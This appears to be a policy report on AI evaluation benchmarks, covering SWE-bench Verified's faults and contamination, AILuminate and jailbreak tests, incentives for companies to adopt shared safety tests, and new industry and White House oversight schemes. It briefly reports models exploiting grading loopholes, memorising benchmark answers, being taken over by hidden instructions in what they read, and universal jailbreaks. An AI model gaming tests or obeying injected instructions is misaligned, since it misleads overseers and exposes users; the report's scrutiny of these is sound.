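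Companies did not all run the same test even when they used the field's most familiar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some problems would not run reliably on their computers. Epoch, which leaves out 16 problems itself, expects the effect on scores to be very small. The omissions matter more as a sign that the field defined the benchmark loosely.

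Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

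- 35.5 per cent had tests that demanded details the description never mentioned. One required the model to give a function a particular name that it had no way of knowing.
- 18.8 per cent had tests for extra features. In one case the description covered a single fault, but the tests checked the repair of three.
- 5.1 per cent had other problems.

OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, still well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models may have had little left to gain legitimately.

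Some models' scores were also rising because they had seen the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or the original programmers' fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

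On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. This gave one company a lot of influence, since OpenAI had helped create the benchmark and competed on it before declaring it unfit. But OpenAI published specific faulty problems that any programmer can check, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but soon found problems with it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

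### If a rule named one benchmark

Suppose a law passed in late 2024 had required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. About 18 months after launching the benchmark, the company behind it would have been telling everyone to stop using it. Lawmakers who switched to SWE-bench Pro would then have had to amend the law again.

In the meantime, the score could have misled regulators in either direction. Tests that reject correct answers lower scores, so a model with the capability might stay below the rule's threshold. Memorised answers raise scores and could trigger the rule for a model that is no more capable than its predecessor. SWE-bench Pro also had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which raises scores too. A regulator could not tell from the total score which error was larger.

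Saturation is a smaller problem for regulators than for researchers. If every leading model scored 95 per cent on a sound test of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, the test would be useless for ranking them, but the scores would be clear and alarming evidence that all of them had those skills. Akhtar and colleagues make the related point that saturation can mean real mastery of a task. Regulators might therefore have to pay to maintain a benchmark after researchers have lost interest in it.

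A more durable rule would name the capability and let a technical body choose the test, specify its settings and replace it when it fails. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, refresh its questions regularly and publish margins of error. The body could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to find which score on the new test matches the old limit. One drawback of this flexibility is that companies would have a reason to lobby for an easier replacement.

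### Why safety benchmarks spread less

Researchers usually gain less from a good result on a safety benchmark than from one on a capability benchmark. Koch and colleagues describe a field in which researchers earn credit for record scores, but a record on a test of dangerous capability is bad news. On a test of refusals, a model can get full marks by refusing everything. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer capability scores. Cost and secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because StrongREJECT is nearly absent from the results that Stanford HAI collected, even though its questions are public and software can grade the answers. Hacking benchmarks have spread more widely, probably because the same skill is useful to defenders and success is easy to check.

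Secrecy matters more for tests about biological and chemical weapons than for coding tests. SWE-bench could spread because anyone could download it, but publishing detailed questions about making a weapon might help someone make one. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They say that reports on refusal tests tend to withhold the questions, and that summaries of expert red teaming almost never include the procedure or the reasons for the danger threshold. They give no count to support this judgement of typical practice. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview. It was released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations, but outsiders still could not repeat the important tests.

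Under one proposal, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would send hazardous material to a confidential panel. Authors who could not show the material even to the panel could mention their result but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. Such a panel could give a secret test some scientific standing, but the test would still lack the open leaderboard and easy access that helped SWE-bench spread.

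Safety tests also have less obvious right answers. In programming, a project's own tests at least define success, though even those were often wrong. For a test of refusals, someone has to decide how much detail makes an answer harmful. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Chouldechova and others, who found that differences in reported success rates for attacks on models often came from how researchers measured those rates. For weapons, the main concern is what a person could do with the model's help, which a written quiz measures only indirectly.

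Human testing is also expensive to repeat. SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 expert reviews once, and software has graded every model since. A trial like the 200-volunteer one described earlier needs new volunteers for each model, because people who have practised the procedures are no longer novices. Models set new records every few months, so a developer might replace a model before the trial's results are out. OpenAI has had a milder form of this problem with GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary.

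### Shared testing software

Shared software can reduce the engineering work, at least for automated tests. The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, so that each group does not have to write its own. Epoch AI uses it to run SWE-bench Verified. Inspect provides the tool that models use to view and edit files, and an extension called Inspect-SWE lets Epoch test models inside commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Epoch's choice is evidence that outside testers find Inspect practical, but it is little evidence of what software AI developers use for the tests in their system cards.

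Inspect also leaves important decisions to its users. Epoch, for example, cut off internet access, limited how much text a model could process and deleted the part of each project's history that contained the human solution. When it overhauled its tools, test environments and text limits in February 2026, scores on the benchmark rose significantly. It upgraded Inspect the next day and expected no change in scores. Testers who want comparable results therefore need to share their settings as well as the software.

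## What would lead a company to adopt a shared safety test?

A company has a commercial reason to adopt a shared safety test if it expects the test to earn or save more than it costs. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who never pay the developer, while the developer pays for much of the testing. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to test for faults that upset customers than for dangers that could kill many people.

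### What a company pays and what it gets

An automated test costs little in staff time. For a trial with human volunteers, delaying the launch probably costs more than the staff. If a new model would earn $50 million a week, a three-week trial would postpone $150 million of revenue, and the company could lose some of it for good if a rival launched first.

Testing can also expose secrets, such as the techniques that drew out the model's best performance. A bad result that becomes public may drive away customers, attract regulators and help anyone who later sues.

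A shared test may also limit how a company runs its product. Under the rules of MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, a developer that advertises a grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, safety features and standing instructions (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). It must label any altered version as untested, and it may not train the system to refuse questions on the test's topics. Breaking the rules can lead to a public correction or a permanent ban. A company that changes its chatbot every few weeks would have to keep retesting it or stop advertising the grade.

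The benefits are harder to quantify. A good grade may reassure buyers, and evidence of careful testing may help in court. A shared test can also make compliance cheaper. MLCommons points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, sets out procedures but no measure of acceptable risk. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists records, such as logs and results for each hazard, that a company could keep from one round of testing and reuse for ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework and other schemes.

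Companies that help write a test also gain influence over later rules. Two ISO/IEC standards on AI testing now cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, and MLCommons recruits for its working groups with the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta's research laboratory have worked with the group behind AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Participation takes few resources and doesn't oblige a company to publish a grade, so a long list of contributors is weak evidence of adoption. Participation also gives companies a chance to steer the test towards hazards that their models already handle well.

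### Why the first company may wait for the others

Part of the benefit of adopting a shared safety test depends on whether other companies adopt it too. One company's grade means little to a buyer who has nothing to compare it with, but it becomes useful once most rivals publish theirs. Economists call this a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985) showed that when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the same market can settle on wide use or on very little, depending on what buyers expect. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that companies can stay with an old standard even when they would all prefer a new one, because none is sure that the others will follow.

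A simple model applies this idea to safety tests. A company adopts the test if

b + s + v·x > c

where b is the company's own benefit from the test, s is any outside inducement, v is the value it would get from adoption by every company, x is the share of companies that have already adopted, and c is the cost.

With the invented values b = 1, v = 6 and c = 4, and no inducement, a company adopts if 1 + 6x is greater than 4, which means that more than half of companies must already have adopted. The first adopter would pay 4 and get 1, but if every company adopted, each would pay 4 and get 7. The industry could remain at either extreme, even though every company would be better off with universal adoption.

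An inducement above 3 makes adoption worthwhile for the first company. Later companies need less because x has risen. In an industry of ten companies, the second needs an inducement above 2.4, the third above 1.8, the fourth above 1.2 and the fifth above 0.6. The sixth would break even without an inducement, so it needs only a very small one, and the last four adopt without any. A sponsor that could offer each company a different sum could therefore get the whole industry to adopt for a little over 9 units in total. A smaller general inducement of 1.5 would not persuade the first company to adopt, but it would lower the tipping point from a half to a quarter. A legal duty with penalties would work like a very large s.

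The model treats all companies as identical, but a developer with weak safeguards faces a higher cost of adopting the test because it expects a bad result. If its cost, c, is 8, it will not adopt even when every other company has, because its benefit can never exceed 7. The companies that stay out could therefore be the ones whose AI systems most need testing.

The model also leaves out what a company gains by skipping the test in a race. While its rivals hold back their models for testing, that company gets to market first, and this advantage may grow as more rivals adopt the test. If the advantage is worth 4x, the adoption rule becomes 1 + 6x − 4x > 4, which no value of x satisfies. Network effects would then be too weak to sustain adoption, however many companies adopted the test at the start.

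Competing tests can cause a milder version of the same problem. If 60 per cent of companies adopt a test but split evenly between two that buyers can't compare, x is only 0.3 for each, and the benefit of 2.8 is less than the cost. Such a split could happen. On 1 December 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools developed with Microsoft and other companies (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026). Microsoft also backs AILuminate's assurance programme. Artificial Analysis has already built Model Risk Bench's list of risks into its safety index, which could help the list spread.

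The values of b, v and c also depend on how fully a company adopts the test. Running a test in private costs little and earns no trust from buyers. Publishing a comparable result raises both the cost and the benefit. A company that promises to withhold any model that fails could lose its most valuable product, so an industry might tip into universal reporting and still be far from accepting any limit.

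### Whether silence counts against a company

Companies may disclose their results voluntarily if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each worked out a version of this argument. Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, each knows its own score, and buyers assume that any silent company is average for the silent group. If nobody publishes, buyers assume 5.5, so the companies with scores from 6 to 10 publish. The average of the silent group falls to 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. It then falls to 2, so the company with 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with 1 is still silent, so buyers can infer its score.

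The argument requires buyers to notice that a score is missing and conclude that it is bad. Many people who choose a chatbot have probably never heard of the tests. Buyers must also be able to check a published score, since otherwise a company that scored a 2 could claim a 9. Finally, the argument assumes that every company has taken the test. When tests are optional, a company that publishes no score may have done badly or may never have run the test, and a company that expects a bad result can avoid testing. Companies can also choose among dozens of tests and publish only the results that flatter them.

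AILuminate comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. MLCommons runs the official test itself, so companies cannot invent their grades, and it names the systems whose developers opted out. In January 2026, the French-language edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed xAI's Grok-3-Preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron under "Opt Out". Their developers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The Chinese-language edition listed the same three systems in May.

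Those companies evidently preferred refusing publicly to being graded publicly, so the pressure to disclose was too weak to persuade them. The list does not distinguish companies that blocked the test from those that withdrew a result, and a company might reasonably object to having a preview model graded. NVIDIA's refusal is the most surprising because its staff helped write AILuminate.

Outside testers have since published results of their own, so a company gains less by staying silent. FAR.AI, a security research non-profit, tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models to find "universal jailbreaks", which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. It reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that it found 448 on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,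 but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

The tracker's first results included a test of how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it read. Attackers succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against an NVIDIA model, the most vulnerable, and 2.3 per cent of the time against the best Google model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Two of the three companies on the opt-out list have therefore had poor results elsewhere. That fits the idea that companies opt out to hide bad results, but the tests and models were different. Google, which had allowed MLCommons to publish its grades,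 also did badly on some of the new tests. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of attempts on Gray Swan's test of whether models exploit loopholes to get a good score, compared with 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A company has less to lose by joining a shared test if outsiders will publish its bad results anyway, because refusing no longer protects its reputation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". Outsiders can apply less of this pressure with tests of dangerous capabilities, which need the developer's cooperation if the model is closed.

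### How AILuminate works

AILuminate sends a chatbot requests that could lead to harm and counts how often it gives an unacceptable answer. The requests cover 12 hazards in three groups:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property
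- contextual: sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law without a suitable warning

MLCommons has written 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can see, and keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. A panel of AI models grades the answers, and people check a small sample. MLCommons also keeps the panel's design secret, because developers with a copy could use it to filter their chatbots' answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbots perfectly safe.

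The score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. To turn it into a grade, MLCommons divides it by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. "Excellent" is the only grade with an absolute limit, 0.1 per cent, or about 12 violations in 12,000 answers. The table gives the rule for each grade and the 15 English-language results that MLCommons listed in September 2025.

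| Grade | Violating answers | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | 0 | None |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 8 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate | 2 | Mistral Large, Ministral 8B |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1 | OLMo 7b |

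The relative scale suits a buyer who wants to know how a chatbot compares with the alternatives. It would be a poor threshold for danger, because "Good" means only that a system is about as safe as a small model that anyone can download. The standard also changes when those models do, so a law that required a "Good" grade would permit more harmful answers in a year when they were worse.

The grades apply to whole products, including any filters around the model. Mistral's two models were graded "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their answers. A company can therefore improve its grade easily by adding a filter, which also benefits its customers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

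The graders are also imprecise. MLCommons tuned them to avoid passing harmful answers, so they mark many harmless ones as harmful, and the margin of error can span more than one grade. The reference system's score has the same bias, which cancels out part of the error. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the makers of an earlier version of the benchmark listed ways it could create a false sense of safety, and how more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixes. MLCommons has been open about the remaining gaps. For example, it reports in its published checklist that it avoided public sources for its prompts but did not search the web for copies of them.

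### The resilience gap

The main benchmark uses single requests from people with little or moderate knowledge. A skilled attacker would get many more harmful answers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

MLCommons released a draft jailbreak test in October 2025. It gives a system harmful requests, first in ordinary form and then using well-known methods of getting around refusals. The "resilience gap" is the percentage of safe answers before these attacks minus the percentage during them, so a chatbot that falls from 95 to 75 per cent safe answers has a gap of 20 points. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average gap of 19.81 points for 39 text models. Thirty-five of them received a lower grade under attack, 29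 by one level and six by two.

No system scored above "Good" under attack. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" is 23.1 per cent, so a system could give violating answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be rated "Good", though the graders would have flagged some of those answers wrongly. MLCommons does not yet consider the error rates low enough for high-stakes decisions.

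All the models in the jailbreak test were open-weight, and MLCommons withheld their names, as it does for any benchmark still in development. Anonymity protects a company's reputation if its model does badly, but it also prevents buyers from comparing companies. MLCommons planned to release a full version with public leaderboards in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the test as a draft.

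### Who has adopted it

MLCommons chose to grade Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on AILuminate because they were the four developers of greatest public interest, so their named grades don't show that they adopted the test. It also let its sponsors choose to be included. The results are evidence that one organisation can grade many companies in the same way, but they don't establish that any of those developers used the test to decide whether to release a model.

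In September 2025, AILuminate's English table still listed only models from 2024, although the leading developers had released successors. If buyers had been insisting on AILuminate grades, these companies would have had a strong reason to get their new models listed. They may have run the practice test privately, which would count as the shallowest level of adoption.

In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to let developers run private practice tests and official tests before release, to summarise the results in a risk label for buyers, and to adapt the benchmarks to more languages and industries. In the model, early testing could lower c by finding faults before they delay a launch, and a label that buyers recognise could raise v.

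Google and Microsoft are important backers because they develop AI models and sell them to other companies. KPMG could gain work from a market in AI assurance, so its support is weaker evidence that buyers want the label. The announcement described nearly all of this as planned, and set no minimum grade for releasing a model.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

Procurement is the most plausible commercial route to wider use. A bank buying a customer-service chatbot could refuse any product without a recent grade, and a few large customers doing the same could give the first adopter the incentive it needs. MLCommons invites organisations to use its grades when they assess suppliers, and Gray Swan and NVIDIA have developed 12 benchmarks for businesses in areas such as data protection, content safety and bias. This suggests that test builders expect demand from buyers, but there is little public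 evidence that any frontier developer has changed its testing after losing a contract.

Insurers could have a similar effect by charging less for systems that pass a test. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for them. It requires continuing technical tests, red teaming and incident response plans. Goel and colleagues say that companies could reuse their AILuminate records to meet AIUC-1, but this does not show that an insurer has changed a developer's behaviour. AIUC-1 applies to agents that businesses deploy, so it most directly affects the companies that build those agents, which may then ask the model's developer for evidence.

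An insurer can't set a fair discount for a good test result without knowing how much such a result reduces losses. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That gives insurers more cases to study, but the count doesn't show how much the incidents cost or whether the systems involved had passed a test. Insurers also can't use past claims to reliably price a catastrophe that has never happened.

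Legal liability can encourage testing or discourage it. A company that has run the accepted test can point to it as evidence of reasonable care. Courts may also expect a precaution that an industry has been slow to take. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), judges held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios then. If a safety test were widely used, it would be easier to argue that a developer should have run it. But a bad result in a company's files could prove that the company knew about a danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

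Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a disaster that causes ten times that much damage costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. Insurance is also limited, because each policy caps the payout. The private incentives described here are therefore better suited to preventing frequent, moderate harms than catastrophic ones.

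### Product safety and catastrophic risk

AILuminate is a product-safety test. MLCommons intends it for "general-purpose, low-risk chat applications", and most of its hazards are things a business would not want its chatbot to say to a customer. The category for indiscriminate weapons overlaps with catastrophic risk, but it records only whether an answer enables, encourages or endorses making such a weapon. It can't establish whether the model would help a determined group more than a search engine would. AILuminate also doesn't test whether an AI agent could carry out a cyberattack or escape human control.

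Some shared tests of safeguards focus more on severe dangers. Scale AI's *Fortress* argues that many benchmarks of general harm lack depth on national security. It has more than 1,010 expert-written prompts on weapons, terrorism and serious crime, and pairs each with a harmless request so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. Because it tests safeguards, it complements capability tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

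FAR.AI's results illustrate why wide adoption matters for this second kind of test. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so one company's strong safeguards prevent little harm if a rival's equally capable model is easy to break. The public therefore benefits most when the last few developers adopt the test, but those developers receive only a small part of that benefit. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, compared with more than $14,200 on each of the two models that resisted every attack. Those two models are evidence that stronger safeguards are feasible, so xAI and Google could probably have built them if they had made them a higher priority.

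## Can the companies set and enforce common tests themselves?

The large developers already cooperate on how to test, and in 2026 three of them began planning an organisation that could set common rules. As of early December, though, none of their schemes appears to require every member to run the same test for a dangerous capability, and none has a publicly announced penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

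### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum.

The Forum's members have agreed mainly on vocabulary and good practice. In March 2025 they also signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a new way to get weapons advice out of a chatbot, it can warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. Even a company that cared only about its own product would benefit from these warnings, which may be why the members agreed to share them.

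Each member still decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model, what score would be alarming, what to publish and whether to delay a release. Two members could therefore follow all of the Forum's advice and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would run common tests on the most advanced models before release, checking for cyber, biological and deceptive or agentic dangers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review. Once the testing had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States.

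The rule would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but not to start-ups or academic systems. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The companies would provide most of the money, because Hassabis thought the body would need a large budget for expert staff and computing power.

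The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the aim but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis expected companies to volunteer partly because being tested would mark them as important. That prestige gives a developer little reason to volunteer if it expects to fail.

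By September the plan had lost its government backing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

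The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The order did not win enough support inside the administration, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李 adds, in a Chinese account of The Information's story (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

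Under the reported plan, the authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify outside auditors

The authority would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but its planners had not agreed whether it should run safety tests itself. Some wanted it to add to the tests already run by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. If the authority only supports other people's testing, it may publish a testing standard while each company still chooses its own tests. Someone who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that another organisation might not solve the problem, since companies and policymakers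 sometimes create organisations in response to public worry.

Membership was also undecided. The planners expected Meta and many developers of open-weight models to be outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis had not explained how an American body could make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Stan noted that the authority's enforcement powers were still unspecified.

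The companies appear to have wanted people with standing outside the industry. Candidates for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, whose 2022 job advertisement described tests that companies could commit to, was a candidate for scientific adviser. According to 李, the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

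One news aggregator has since claimed that the authority is operating, but the companies do not appear to have announced this, and established news outlets have reported only a plan.

### The White House Accord

The companies made broader but looser promises on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories include Meta and NVIDIA, whose leaders had resisted new regulation. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

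The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises the one-page document. Each company promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
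- an independent external auditor to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the team and the auditor

Neither this summary nor the news coverage of the Accord names a test that all six companies must run. The signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", so they could adopt one later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time".

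A government task force now oversees the work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) also mentions the cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps.

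| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

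The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice. In January a journalist can ask all six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal would be embarrassing. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that no company has a deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet every deadline by hiring people, publishing plans and holding a meeting, without learning anything new about its models.

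Each company might also write its own "minimum internal standards", in which case an auditor could correctly report that a company had followed a very weak standard. A minimum shared by all six would be more useful, but the White House's published wording does not guarantee one.

Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. If that's right, xAI would have to either join an organisation its rivals founded or deal with the government through it as a non-member.

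### What an outside auditor would do

Hiring an external auditor could mean anything from a two-week review of company documents to a permanent team with access to the company's computers. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues tried to make such differences clear in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security and assess its systems and practices against outside standards, which requires secure access to confidential information.

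They also want auditors to examine the whole company, since a safe result for one model is little evidence of how the company protects its servers or uses unreleased models. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from wide use, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

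- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, comparable to the best outside assessments that developers allow today. The auditor still has to take a good deal of the company's information on trust.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company.
- AAL-3 requires deeper checks and leaves less to trust.
- AAL-4 calls for continuous verification that could detect a company's attempts to deceive its auditors. It would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

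The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need technical research first.

At the lowest level, an auditor of the 200-volunteer trial described earlier might read the company's results and interview the staff who ran it. With more access, the auditor could inspect the raw scores and confirm that the volunteers used the model the company later released. Under AAL-4, the auditor would also need evidence that the company had no stronger, untested model elsewhere on its computers.

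The levels measure the quality of the audit, not how dangerous the model is, and two companies with AAL-2 audits could still have run different tests. But if the six signatories of the Accord had to publish their auditors' assurance levels, outsiders could at least see which companies had accepted serious scrutiny. The December deadlines don't set an assurance level.

### Evaluators inside the companies

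Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders more continuous access. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers embed third-party evaluators in their companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

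An evaluator embedded in a company could watch a model during training and see how staff use it before the public does, and so notice dangers that a test before release would miss. METR's work on four developers' internal models in May 2026 is the nearest precedent, but it was a single exercise.

The arrangement's value depends on what evaluators are allowed to do with their findings. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can warn its managers but not its rivals or the public. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Fixed terms, a right to report serious dangers to a government body and protection from dismissal would reduce both problems.

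Neither pledge has yet led to a well-documented appointment. Coverage of the December meeting was about external auditors and had nothing on embedded evaluators, so it is unclear how far either company has got.

### What FINRA has that the new authority would lack

The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes violations. Its members fund it, but its power comes from the law and from a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

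| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join | Undecided |
| Public supervision | The SEC inspects FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules | None, under the reported plan |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not specified |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not specified |

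FINRA's penalties have force because membership is compulsory, and a brokerage firm that it expels generally can't go on dealing with the public. A developer could leave the Standards Authority and still release its model the next day.

If FINRA became too lenient, the SEC could change FINRA's rules or take action against it. The SEC also protects FINRA's members from unfair treatment. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to use that much government power unsupervised.

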